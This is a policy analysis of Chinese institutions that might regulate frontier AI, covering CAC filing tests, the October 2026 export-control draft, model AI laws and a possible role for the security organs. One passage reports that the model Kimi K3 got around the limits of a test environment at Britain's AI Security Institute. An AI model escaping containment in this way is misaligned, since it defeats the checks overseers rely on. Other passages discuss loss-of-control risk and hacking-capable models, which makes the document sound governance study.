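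The premier's annual report to that month's session of the legislature mentioned improving AI governance for the first time. The NDRC's report promised faster work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks, so the NDRC has at least a stated interest in AI's dangers as well as in growth. At the same session, Miao Wei, a former industry minister, asked for an emergency mechanism involving several departments, with regular drills. AI had entered the national emergency plan a year earlier, so he evidently did not think the plan was enough. Scholars have drafted comprehensive AI laws, but Concordia AI saw no sign that the legislature was about to pass one and expected it to keep adding provisions to existing statutes.

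### The export controls of October 2026

The strongest government measure on dangerous AI abilities so far came from trade officials. RANE noted that Reuters reported in July 2026 that officials had met Chinese AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licences for advanced models. The officials also considered making the theft or leaking of model technology an offence under the National Security Law, and limiting the funding of start-ups. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a narrower proposal, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. Twenty-three of them concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

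According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the proposal would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive state data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. It would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. In its published answers to reporters, the commerce ministry said that such tools could be used to attack critical systems and could endanger national security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained them. It also said that it wanted AI to stay under human control.

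The catalogue is still a draft, though many press accounts treated all this as settled. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Only the registration requirement is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to notify the commerce ministry before they transfer or license a listed technology abroad, or before their listed technology comes under foreign ownership. They must report the recipient, the country, the purpose and the approximate price. The requirement also covers deals that were under way but unfinished on that date. Registration shows the ministry what technology is leaving the country, but the announcement does not require companies to wait for approval before exporting.

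The draft's exemptions are generous. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers falls outside the list. New open-source releases of AI technology would get automatic licences, as would Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad and joint research that uses foreign resources. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not access through an API, which lets customers use a model online while it stays on its owner's servers. A foreign customer could therefore use a powerful Chinese model remotely without an export licence.

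These exemptions suggest that the ministries care at least as much about keeping valuable technology in Chinese hands as about preventing misuse. A criminal who wants help with an attack needs access to a capable model, whoever owns the underlying technology. The automatic licences for open-source releases are hard to explain as a safeguard against misuse, since nobody can recall a model that anyone may download. The API exemption is easier to explain that way, because the Chinese company can still monitor its users and cut them off, which it cannot do after transferring a model permanently. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may later sort open models into tiers with different controls.

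The controls also differ from model evaluation in that officials sort technologies into categories and companies check whether their products fall into one. The announcement does not require the commerce ministry to test models, and a Chinese company may keep building and using a technology at home even if it is not allowed to sell it abroad.

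## The view that existing regulators will take on the task

The CAC already decides whether a company may offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. Some analysts therefore expect China to handle frontier AI by expanding what its existing regulators check, without creating a new institution. The CAC would add tests for dangerous abilities to the registration filing that companies already complete. TC260 and the research institutes would supply the tests, and the NDRC would settle disputes between agencies.

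The best argument for this view is that the filing system already runs at scale and companies know how to use it. Baidu released its Ernie Bot chatbot 16 days after the 2023 measures on generative AI took effect. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed a national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). A new agency would need staff, a budget, a rank and probably a place in the next reorganisation plan, and the CAC and several ministries would have to give up work to it. The CAC can change filing requirements much faster by having TC260 revise a standard.

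### Who holds this view, and how firmly

No single writer defends every part of this view, and most who support part of it are describing the present. Sheehan sees the CAC as the regulator and the NDRC as the coordinator. His *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) calls the registration and testing system flexible and notes that regulators have already used its tools for labelling, companion chatbots and agents. He also thinks the CAC is the best counterpart for American officials who want to discuss mandatory testing of frontier models. His only forecast is that TC260's new working group on AI safety will become an important part of how the party-state deals with frontier risks. He does not predict whether the Party will create a new body, and he warns that parts of his account of the bureaucracy are informed speculation.

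Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, explains why Chinese regulators keep adding to existing rules. She says each rule responded to a problem that a new use of AI had already caused. Recommendation algorithms led to rules in 2022, deepfakes to another set that year, chatbots to the 2023 measures, and AI companions to the 2026 rule. *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026) calls this approach "small, fast and targeted" and says that each rule builds on the ones before it. Zhang has first-hand knowledge of the system, since the national standard for filing tests lists her among its main drafters.

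Zhang's account supports this view less than it first seems to. She writes that regulators respond to "concrete and observable risks, rather than hypothetical future scenarios". This approach works for cyberattacks, which already do visible damage, but works poorly for engineered pathogens, because the first observable case could be an epidemic. It also suggests tests for hacking ability would come first. Zhang expects the separate rules to lead eventually to a more comprehensive legal framework, which could keep or replace the present regulators.

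CnAISDA was set up as a network rather than a single agency. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers commentary that summarises a Carnegie Endowment paper by the same writers, calls this design pragmatic, because a single agency would have meant picking a winner among competing institutions. This explains a decision the government had already made, but supporters of the view can reasonably infer that a proposal for a new agency would meet the same rivalry. However, the Party has overridden such rivalries in its reorganisations, and the commentary leaves open that CnAISDA might take on domestic work later.

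Collin Hogue-Spears, an independent researcher who wrote a book on China's AI market, makes the firmest forecast in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*. He argues that Beijing will extend the filing system when a Chinese company builds a model with abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos. He expects officials and trusted institutions to test the model first, then vetted customers to use it online under monitoring, and the public to get a reduced version later. Concordia AI noted a staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in September 2026, but companies can stage a release for their own reasons. His forecast rests mainly on past practice, and Chinese regulators have not yet had to decide on a model they considered this dangerous.

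### What would have to change in a filing

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard on which the filing tests have been based since November 2025, lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations, and seven concern the rights of other people. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The list does not mention biological weapons or hacking. Some categories, such as content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, could be read to cover these, but a company can meet the standard without asking its model any questions about pathogens.

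Suppose the CAC wanted a filing to show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid. TC260 would first add both dangers to the list of risks, which is the easy part, and the company would then write questions about them. The standard sets a minimum of 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. It also keeps the 2024 version's 2,000-question minimum and 90 per cent pass mark.

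That pass mark would not work for a rare but catastrophic danger. If twenty questions in a 2,000-question bank were about pathogens, a model could give dangerous answers to all twenty, answer everything else acceptably, and still score about 99 per cent. With fifty such questions, it would score about 97.5 per cent. Biological and cyber dangers would each need a separate, much stricter pass mark.

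The tests would also have to change, because a question bank shows only how a model answers questions. A test for dangerous abilities has to show what a person could do with the model's help, or what the model could do with tools. Chinese institutes already run tests of this kind for hacking. Concordia AI reported that CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models in 2025 and found that non-experts could get working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners built a harder test, PACEbench, in which a model has to attack several connected machines protected by real defences. TC260 could turn work like this into a standard fairly quickly.

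Existing regulators would take longer to address biological risks. CAICT's 2025 safety report did not discuss biological weapons. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has begun to evaluate such risks, using software from Britain's AI Security Institute, but AI Frontiers judged Chinese work in this area far less developed than American and British work in 2025. The government's more recent effort, a state-led safety benchmark, seems to have other priorities. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the benchmark was under way and named data leaks and false answers among the concerns behind it.

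The CAC would also have to decide who runs the tests. Companies now assess their own models and have an obvious reason to avoid finding a dangerous ability. Chinese standards already allow a developer to hire an outside assessor, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). For biological and cyber dangers, the CAC would probably have to make outside assessment compulsory and choose the laboratories. It would also have to restrict who sees the test material, because a good set of questions about making a pathogen is itself hazardous.

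A laboratory could not do this for all 446 services that filed in 2025, and most of them would not need it. The CAC would need a rule for selecting models. The 2026 rule on AI companions is a partial precedent. According to a University of Cologne commentary, it requires a security assessment when a service launches, after major technical changes, and when the service passes one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. But user numbers are a poor guide to dangerous abilities, because a model is as capable on its first day as a year later. A threshold based on computing power or a short preliminary test would make more sense.

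Changes after release are another weak point. Under the current standard, a company reassesses its own model after an important update. An application that calls an already filed model usually needs only a local registration, even though connecting a model to new tools can make it much better at hacking. Hogue-Spears suggests stricter checks after a model is retrained or given new tools, and conditions on who may use it. Such conditions would let the CAC approve a model only for certain users, such as vetted security companies, when it doesn't want to allow a full public release.

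### Which models would escape

Hogue-Spears thinks a wider assessment would require "no new legal theory, only new standards". That is plausible for public chatbots, but the system's rules exclude several other kinds of model, and new standards cannot bring them in.

| Model | Why the filing would miss it |
|---|---|
| A model used only inside a company | The 2023 measures exclude research and internal use |
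| A model offered only to customers abroad | The measures cover services to the public in China |
| A specialist tool for biologists | It may be unable to sway public opinion, which is what triggers a filing |
| A downloaded copy that someone runs privately | The user is not offering a service to the public |

Internal use is the most serious gap, because a model may cause harm while the company is still testing it. The Straits Times reported that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. If a model did the same inside a Chinese company before release, the CAC would get no warning through the filing system. To close this gap, the CAC and its partner agencies would have to rewrite the measures and probably give inspectors access to the companies. As of September 2026, China had not proposed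 placing independent monitors inside AI developers.

The CAC can examine a developer's own chatbot, but if the underlying model is downloadable, other people can copy it, remove its safeguards and run it on their own computers. A useful test would have to take place before the developer publishes the model and measure what the model can do with its refusals removed. Hogue-Spears calls open release the hardest decision for Beijing, partly because free downloads have been China's most successful way of spreading its AI abroad.

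### Objections and replies

Critics of this view say the CAC has little expertise beyond controlling content. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, supports this criticism with conversations from the World AI Conference in July 2026. People close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Biological and chemical misuse got little attention, and most company laboratories did not treat loss of control as a priority.

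But supporters can draw a reply from the same conversations. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories treat safety as compliance with government rules. If that is right, companies will test for little beyond what the filing requires, so changing the filing is a good way to change what they do. Voluntary promises have achieved less. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that nine leading developers published model-specific safety results for only 31 of 857 releases, although they may have run other tests privately.

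The CAC can also draw on outside expertise. The drafters of the 2025 standard included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Outside experts can write and run a test, but someone at the CAC would still have to judge whether an ambiguous result justified holding back a leading company's model. That judgement would depend partly on political priorities at the time. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) shows that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth as the leaders' view of the economy and of China's technological position has changed.

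The case for the NDRC is weaker, because no published document gives it the power to settle disputes over dangerous models. Its public role is growing, however. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, says that in November 2026 an NDRC official described plans for safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, along with laws on data, computing power and algorithms. Planning standards is a much smaller power than overruling the CAC. In a serious dispute the NDRC could try persuasion or take the matter to the leaders above it, so this view also depends on someone more senior.

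The testing bodies also have no power over developers, but they do not need the power to block a model if the CAC can block it on the basis of their reports. The larger problem is that no rule requires the CAC to act on those reports. CAICT rated two of the 15 coding models it tested as high risk, but the rating did not by itself require anyone to withdraw or change them.

A broader AI law could supply that rule, but it is unclear whether one is coming. Chambers, a legal publisher, describes recent legislative work as moving away from a comprehensive law, and MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reported similar signals from a legislative official in April. By August, however, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, Sun Xiaobo, was telling a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation. Such a law could extend the CAC's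 powers to internal models and require it to act on test results, without creating a new agency. Those changes would remove two of the main weaknesses in the case for relying on existing regulators.

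## The view that China needs a dedicated national AI authority

Chinese legal scholars have been drafting a broader AI law since 2023, and their first draft would give enforcement to a new agency. A team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, published it in August 2023. Concordia AI organised the English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), for DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. The draft has no official standing. The CASS team offered it as a reference a few months after the State Council announced that it would work towards an AI law.

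### What the National AI Office could do

Article 12 of the draft creates a National AI Office responsible for AI "development and management", though the office's powers are spread throughout the text. The office would therefore both promote and regulate AI, a combination that also appears in the section on nuclear technology. Other departments, including military ones, would have to cooperate with it, and provinces and large cities would have their own AI departments.

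| Power | Articles | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| List the AI products and services that need a permit | 23, 73 | Must publish the list six months before the law takes effect |
| Grant or refuse permits | 24–27 | 45 days to decide, with one 10-day extension |
| Suspend or revoke permits | 28 | Only after breaches of the law that involve serious or repeated trouble |
| Organise testing and audits, investigate breaches | 51 | No stated power to enter premises or seize equipment |
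| Summon developers, require outside audits, suspend work | 54 | Needs a significant risk or an incident |
| Restrict foreign AI inside China | 59 | Needs harm to China's security, public interest or citizens' rights |
| Fine companies | 61–63 | In serious cases, up to 50 million yuan or 4 per cent of annual revenue |
| Order other state bodies to correct their failures | 70 | Covers only their duties under this law |

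Under Article 70 of the draft, if a state body neglected its duties under the law, either its superior or the AI office could order it to correct the failure. That would give the office a legal way around the rule that organs of equal rank cannot command each other. But the draft does not say what rank the office would have or whom it would report to. Officials in the CAC or the NDRC would probably treat an order from a ministry-level office under a vice-premier very differently from one from a bureau inside a rival ministry.

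### Permits and the negative list

The list in Article 23 is a "negative list", a term also used in China's rules on foreign investment. A company could work on anything on the list if it had a permit, although the name suggests a ban and at least one early commentator read it that way. To get one, the company would have to be Chinese, with a Chinese citizen in charge, and have qualified safety staff, an ethics review system and an emergency plan. It would also have to submit a security assessment.

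On paper, the CASS draft reaches much further than the present rules because its permit covers research and development as well as services to the public. A company would need permission before it trained a listed model, even if it meant to use the model only internally. The most serious gap in the CAC's filing system is that it does not cover such internal use. Under Article 29, the company would also have to apply again if technical improvements or new kinds of users changed the risk.

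The draft is less clear about how the office would decide which models to list. A model can't be tested before it is trained, so a training permit would have to rest on something known in advance, such as computing power or intended use. The draft mentions neither. Its criteria are the AI's importance to the economy and society, and the harm that would follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, stole or misused it. These criteria suit a system that runs a power grid, and they cover a model that criminals could misuse. They fit poorly with a model that escapes its developer's control, even though other articles in the draft require human control.

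The draft regulates AI outside the list fairly lightly. Providers would file their details within ten working days of launching a service, whereas providers of public chatbots must currently register before launch. Most chatbots would therefore face a lighter check than they do today, unless the CAC's existing rules stayed in force alongside the new law.

The text also shows signs of haste. Article 63 punishes companies that work without a permit, but it cites Article 32 as the rule they have broken. Article 32 lets members of the public ask the office questions, and the ban is in Article 24.

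Two later versions, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) and Zhou, Cao and colleagues' *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (June 2025), still require permits for AI on the list and registration for the rest. Version 3.0 adds protection for whistleblowers and a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI. The drafters' summary of version 3.0 calls for "technically capable supervisory bodies" and does not name the National AI Office. The plural could mean the office and its local branches, or that the team now wants to strengthen several existing regulators.

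### Nine dragons

In DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), a collection of short commentaries on the CASS draft, Mingli Shi explains that the drafters wanted a single office to prevent confusion among several authorities that all claim the same job. Shi describes this problem with a traditional Chinese image, "nine dragons governing the water," and doubts that creating a single office would be enough to prevent it.

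Shi's evidence comes from privacy law. Zhou Hanhua, another CASS scholar, had argued for a new agency to protect personal data. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 instead gave the CAC the job of coordinating the existing regulators. Two years later, the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police and others each still supervised part of the field. Shi concludes that an AI office would just be one more regulator among many unless it had explicit powers to investigate, make rules and enforce them, and the existing bodies gave up some of theirs.

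The CASS draft only partly meets that standard. The office could make rules and punish companies, and it would have a general duty to investigate. But the draft doesn't clearly take powers away from any other body. Article 12 leaves other departments their "respective responsibilities", and Articles 39 and 40 leave safety assessments and ethics reviews to existing national rules. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, another of DigiChina's contributors, points out that the draft does not explain how the negative list would relate to the science ministry's ethics reviews. A developer could get a permit from the office and still face an objection from a ministry.

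Qiheng Chen, writing in the same collection, thinks the office's boundaries depend on which AI harms are too new for existing laws and regulators to deal with. Frontier AI plausibly poses such harms, because one general-purpose model might help with both a cyberattack and a pathogen, and no current regulator has the job of testing for both and acting on the results. An office with only that task would take little authority from existing agencies. The CASS office would also handle ordinary registrations, consumer complaints and public education about AI ethics, so it would meet resistance from almost every agency in the field. The narrower office looks easier to create, but both would find it hardest to win the power to hold back a model that other parts of the government want to use.

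### The rival drafts

Zhang Linghan, the law professor whose account of step-by-step regulation appeared in the previous section, also helped write a competing draft, led from the China University of Political Science and Law. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) would not create a new agency. Article 58 would set up a coordination mechanism, and Article 59 would leave each State Council department in charge of AI in its own field. Companies would need a licence only where another law required one.

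This draft replaces the negative list with a category called "critical AI". It includes AI in critical infrastructure, AI that seriously affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) above some threshold of computing power, size and use. Developers of critical AI would have to assess its risks at least once a year, keep an emergency plan and report security problems. Regulators would run their own regular assessments, random tests and drills. Article 64 adds a national testing platform that companies could also use, with shared data and standards.

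The draft, which keeps the existing regulators, gives officials stronger inspection powers than its CASS rival. Article 65 of the draft lets them question people, copy records, visit sites where they suspect a breach and, with approval, seize equipment. Oddly, the CASS proposal calls for a new office but does not spell out these powers.

The draft is weakest on who decides what counts as critical. Article 62 gives this task to "the State" without naming a department. If the CAC thought a model was critical and the industry ministry disagreed, the matter would go to the coordination mechanism, but the draft does not say who would chair the mechanism or whether its decisions would be binding. Institutional loyalty explains little of the design, since six of the seven drafters were university academics. The seventh, Cheng Ying, worked at CAICT, which is under the industry ministry, and the ministry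 would keep its powers under this plan.

A third group, at Nanjing University, published its "AI Basic Law 1.0" on 9 April 2026. As Concordia AI describes it, the draft is 13 pages long, against about 30 for each of the other two, because it sets out principles and leaves the details to later rules, including departmental ones. It bans some uses, such as terrorism and unlawful mass surveillance, and defines a high-risk class that includes AI able to spread content or mobilise people on a large scale. Its lead author, Chen Kun, had earlier proposed a basic law alongside separate laws on risk, innovation and the public sector. Concordia AI's account mentions no new regulator, and the draft's reliance on departmental rules also suggests that existing departments would fill in the details.

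Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes followed with a draft AI law in October 2026. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said that the draft protects users' rights and also addresses companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work and too many procedures before launch. A single national regulator could spare companies from reporting the same facts to several agencies, but a permit system would add another procedure before launch. Zhejiang's draft was probably not the only one that autumn, since the 15 October issue of AI Safety in China announced news of "expert draft AI Laws".

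Only the first of these drafts clearly calls for a new national regulator. The scholars agree much more on the need for a law than on whether China needs a new regulator.

### Expertise and authority

The Asia Society identifies a similar problem but doesn't propose an office like the one CASS proposed. It argues that to close the "expertise-authority gap" between testers and decision-makers, a government has to bring together technical testing, national security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and access to the top leaders. China has all five, but they are spread across different institutions.

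An American example shows how part of the gap could be closed. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers in a top-secret setting. The testers have nuclear knowledge, security clearance and access to the models, a combination that the Asia Society does not see in China. But the arrangement covers only one kind of danger and gives the testers no power over a model's release. The US executive order of June 2026 does not grant that power either. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release for classified testing, mainly of hacking abilities, but developers may refuse.

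A National AI Office would have legal authority from its first day but few people able to use it well. Article 57 of the CASS draft requires the office to build specialised teams, but the people it would want already work for the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the companies. Article 51 seems to allow the office to hire these institutes to do its testing. It would still need enough experts of its own to notice when a test was badly designed.

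### Pressure from the talks with Washington

Foreign governments could push China towards a single counterpart. After Donald Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (AI Safety in China, 2026) said the dialogue promised to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety. The Asia Society thinks it could force China to concentrate testing in a smaller, "empowered" group of CnAISDA's members. The Asia Society also says it would like this to happen, so its forecast is partly a recommendation.

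CnAISDA was created partly in response to foreign expectations, but only as a network, and concentrating its work now would mean choosing between its members. Choosing the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence would be awkward for talks with Americans, because the US government put it on a trade blacklist in 2025. Choosing CAICT would favour the industry ministry over the CAC. Concentrating the work in fewer laboratories would organise expertise better, but somebody would still have to give those laboratories authority.

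Chinese leaders also have little reason to reorganise several ministries to match CAISI, the US testing centre, because its own future is unclear. According to the Asia Society, the White House forced out the centre's new head four days into his job in April 2026. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. A practical need, such as having to answer calls on the incident channel agreed in September, might give Chinese leaders a stronger reason.

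### Why legislators are waiting

After an NDRC press conference on 3 November 2026, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no national law devoted to AI but would speed up "basic" and "comprehensive" AI legislation. The legislature's standing committee voted on a batch of laws on 6 November, and Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists measures on corruption, water and Antarctica but none on AI. Even if a "basic" law is passed, it could resemble Nanjing's short statement of principles, which legislators could pass without deciding who regulates what.

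Meanwhile, legislators are writing AI into other laws. Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported in August that the draft revision of the road traffic law had a chapter on autonomous vehicles. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng, of the academy that produced the model law, and Dai Xin, of Peking University, defend this approach. They argue that narrow rules fit better because AI poses different risks in different industries, and that courts and local experiments should supply experience before a national law is written. For the next three to five years, they want better rules on registration and security assessment, which legislators could later turn into law. This would strengthen the CAC's filing system without requiring a new office.

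Others object to the timing. Concordia AI found two articles in state media in April 2026 arguing that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law, or that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) suggests that the wider effects of something new may take about ten years to become visible. Waiting to see those effects is sensible for rules on copyright or employment, but for engineered pathogens it has the same weakness as Zhang's step-by-step approach.

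*中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, expects China to move on to drafting a law but warns against building it only around a list of risks. Its author wants regulators to ask whether a system's abilities, judgement and task match. This is a fair objection to a fixed negative list, since a model's abilities can outgrow its category. The CASS draft partly addresses this objection by having the office update the list periodically.

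If legislation is delayed, little of the AI drafts, including the proposal for a national authority, could survive in the eventual law. According to DigiChina's collection, a CASS team produced a draft privacy law in 2005 at the request of a government office. The effort then stalled for years, and little of the team's text survives in the law that took effect in 2021.

China can create an AI agency through a reorganisation plan, without passing an AI law. The leadership created the National Data Administration this way in 2023, placing it under the NDRC and tasking it with building a national data market. The Asia Society reports that companies have resisted early attempts to take stock of their data. An AI office created the same way would belong to one of the agencies it was supposed to coordinate, and it would still need a law to make developers hand over their models for testing.

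## The view that the Party's security leadership will take charge

A third view of who will oversee frontier AI is that China's leaders will come to see the most capable models as a strategic danger and move the important decisions to a Party commission or to the security organs, mainly the ministries of state security and public security. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on the dangers of AI in the CAC's magazine. His interest lends this view some support because the intelligence service he runs has no formal part in registering chatbots.

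Chen describes six risks, which the finance portal JRJ reprinted in this order:

| Risk | What Chen describes | Who or what causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written rumours and automated accounts | "Hostile forces" and other malicious people |
| Cyberattack | Models that find and exploit software flaws in bulk | Some countries and organisations |
| Espionage and leaks | Data mining by spies, sensitive data typed into foreign AI products, agents open to remote takeover | Foreign intelligence agencies, careless users, insecure tools |
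| Unequal technological development | Trade blacklists, technology controls and closed standards | Countries that are ahead in AI |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility for automated decisions | AI systems and the people who run them |
| Warfare | AI that picks targets and helps commanders decide, as in the US-Israeli conflict with Iran | Militaries |

The passage on cyberattacks comes closest to frontier AI. Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that attack and defence are becoming fully automated. He names no Chinese model there, although RANE judged Z.ai's GLM 5.2 almost as good as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. His list of six risks also omits engineered pathogens and models that escape their developers' control.

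Chen begins by quoting Xi Jinping's instruction, reported by Caixin, to improve the institutions and mechanisms that regulate AI. The instruction is broad and could mean anything from creating a new commission to changing a registration form. According to China Daily's summary, Chen himself proposes closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, and a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning. He also wants laws to cover AI research and development as well as use. This could matter more than the platform, because such laws could apply to a model before its release.

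China Daily mentions no proposal to create a new commission or agency, or to give the CAC's powers to Chen's ministry. It probably would have reported either one, since both would have been news. Its summary doesn't specify who would run the platform. Running it would strengthen the CAC, the existing regulator, but if the state security ministry ran it, intelligence officers might learn of a dangerous model before the CAC did.

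Chen's choice of magazine is also less striking because he writes there regularly. Liu Zhen of the *South China Morning Post* reported on a 2023 article in which Chen warned of AI-driven "cognitive warfare" (attempts to shape what people believe). Jiang (2025), in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*, covered another article, in which Chen called foreign efforts to hold back China's cyber industry the greatest external risk to its cybersecurity.

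### What the top leaders have said

The Central National Security Commission, the Party's top coordinating body for security, took up AI before Chen's article. According to the official account of its May 2023 meeting, the commission called for better security governance of AI and internet data. It also adopted guidelines at that meeting on a national system for monitoring security risks and giving early warning, so Chen's platform could extend existing plans. The commission publishes little about its meetings, so outsiders can't tell how often it has returned to the subject.

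Xi has addressed two Politburo study sessions on AI, in 2018 and April 2025, according to DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*. In 2018 he called for identifying and preventing AI's potential risks and protecting national security, a line that People's Daily still quoted in June 2026. In 2025 he asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, which the five-year plan later adopted. But Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* shows that he also dwelt on China's weaknesses in basic theory and core technology, which is a complaint that progress is too slow.

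A Politburo session in February 2025 on building a safer China is good evidence that the leadership takes AI risk seriously, but weak evidence that it wants the security organs in charge. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that the session placed AI risks within the national security framework, under "public security", alongside disaster prevention, workplace safety, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity. "Public safety" might be a better translation, since civilian regulators handle most of these fields and intelligence agencies handle hardly any.

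Xi has gone further than Chen on the most extreme danger, loss of control over AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns for international limits on AI, quotes his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, in which he said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and keep AI under human control at all times. In the same speech, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), he opposed "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", presumably referring to American technology restrictions. Three months later, the commerce ministry cited national security to defend its own draft export controls, so China does not seem to apply the principle very strictly to its own policies.

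### Why the decisions might move upwards

The best argument for this view is that Xi outranks everyone involved and chairs both the Central Military Commission and the Central National Security Commission. A dispute between the CAC and the NDRC over a model could rise to Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang, but the army answers to neither of them. If leaders thought a model could disable a power grid, they would probably want Xi to settle the matter, regardless of the registration rules.

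The security leadership can also draw on the National Security Law of 2015, which provides for security reviews of key technologies, and of network products and services, that may affect national security. Unlike the CAC's filing system, these reviews do not depend on whether a company offers a chatbot to the public, so officials could try to apply them to an unreleased model without waiting for an AI law. They would still need rules on which models to review and who should test them.

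Another argument for this view is the security services' expertise. The state security ministry already takes part in testing for software vulnerabilities. Foreign researchers have long identified the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which runs a national database of software flaws, as part of the ministry. The centre's interests go beyond ordinary software. Concordia AI noted that a researcher at the centre, writing about TC260's first AI safety framework, drew attention to the provisions on loss of human control and emergency response. Officers who know how to break into networks are well placed to judge whether a model can do so too, and they can work with classified material. The Asia Society saw no sign of classified testing of models in China, though it could be happening in secret.

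The ministry also has reason to test models for its own use. An intelligence service that finds a model with exceptional hacking skills may want to keep the model, and the software flaws it discovers, for its own operations. A civilian regulator would have less reason to hide those flaws from the companies that need to fix them.

Greitens (2025), an American scholar of Chinese security policy, finds that the ministry has also become more visible under Xi and has apparently gained political influence, and that Chen has been building up the laws behind its work. The ministry has been warning the public about AI for years. Vanessa Cai of the *South China Morning Post* reported in 2023 that the ministry thought technologies such as ChatGPT might "fundamentally change" the national security landscape. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) describes a June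 warning about services that give users access to many models through one intermediary. Both warnings appeared on the ministry's social media account, and although such warnings may frighten companies, they do not have the force of a licence decision.

### Three possible bodies

A Party-led system could take at least three forms. No official has publicly proposed any of them, so the chairs and staff below are inferences from how similar bodies work.

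| Design | Likely chair | Likely staff | Nearest thing that exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a task of the Central National Security Commission | Xi | The commission's office, with people from the security organs, the CAC and the army | The commission's 2023 call for better AI security governance |
| A new central AI commission | Xi, or a Standing Committee member such as Cai or Ding | An office in the CAC, the science ministry or a new Party organ | The central commissions for cyberspace and for science and technology |
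| A leading small group with its office in one agency | Cai, Ding or a vice-premier | Officials of the lead agency, such as the CAC, the NDRC or the state security ministry | The reported semiconductor group, whose office in the NDRC is said to have an AI unit |

Published forecasts of any of these are hard to find. Sheehan and the Asia Society, who have mapped the AI bureaucracy most closely, do not predict that the security leadership will take over. Concordia AI thought the Politburo session and the emergency plan of February 2025 pointed towards more concrete measures, but did not say who would carry them out. Some specialists may expect a Party body to take charge but not have said so in print.

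Some researchers inside the security system have also proposed a more modest change. Sheng Xiaobao, Liu Jinming and Yao Qian, who work at an institute of the public security ministry, studied who regulates AI-generated content. They found that the duties of the police, the CAC and the industry ministry are vague and overlap, which weakens enforcement. They recommend drawing clearer boundaries and sharing more information, which would leave all three regulators in place.

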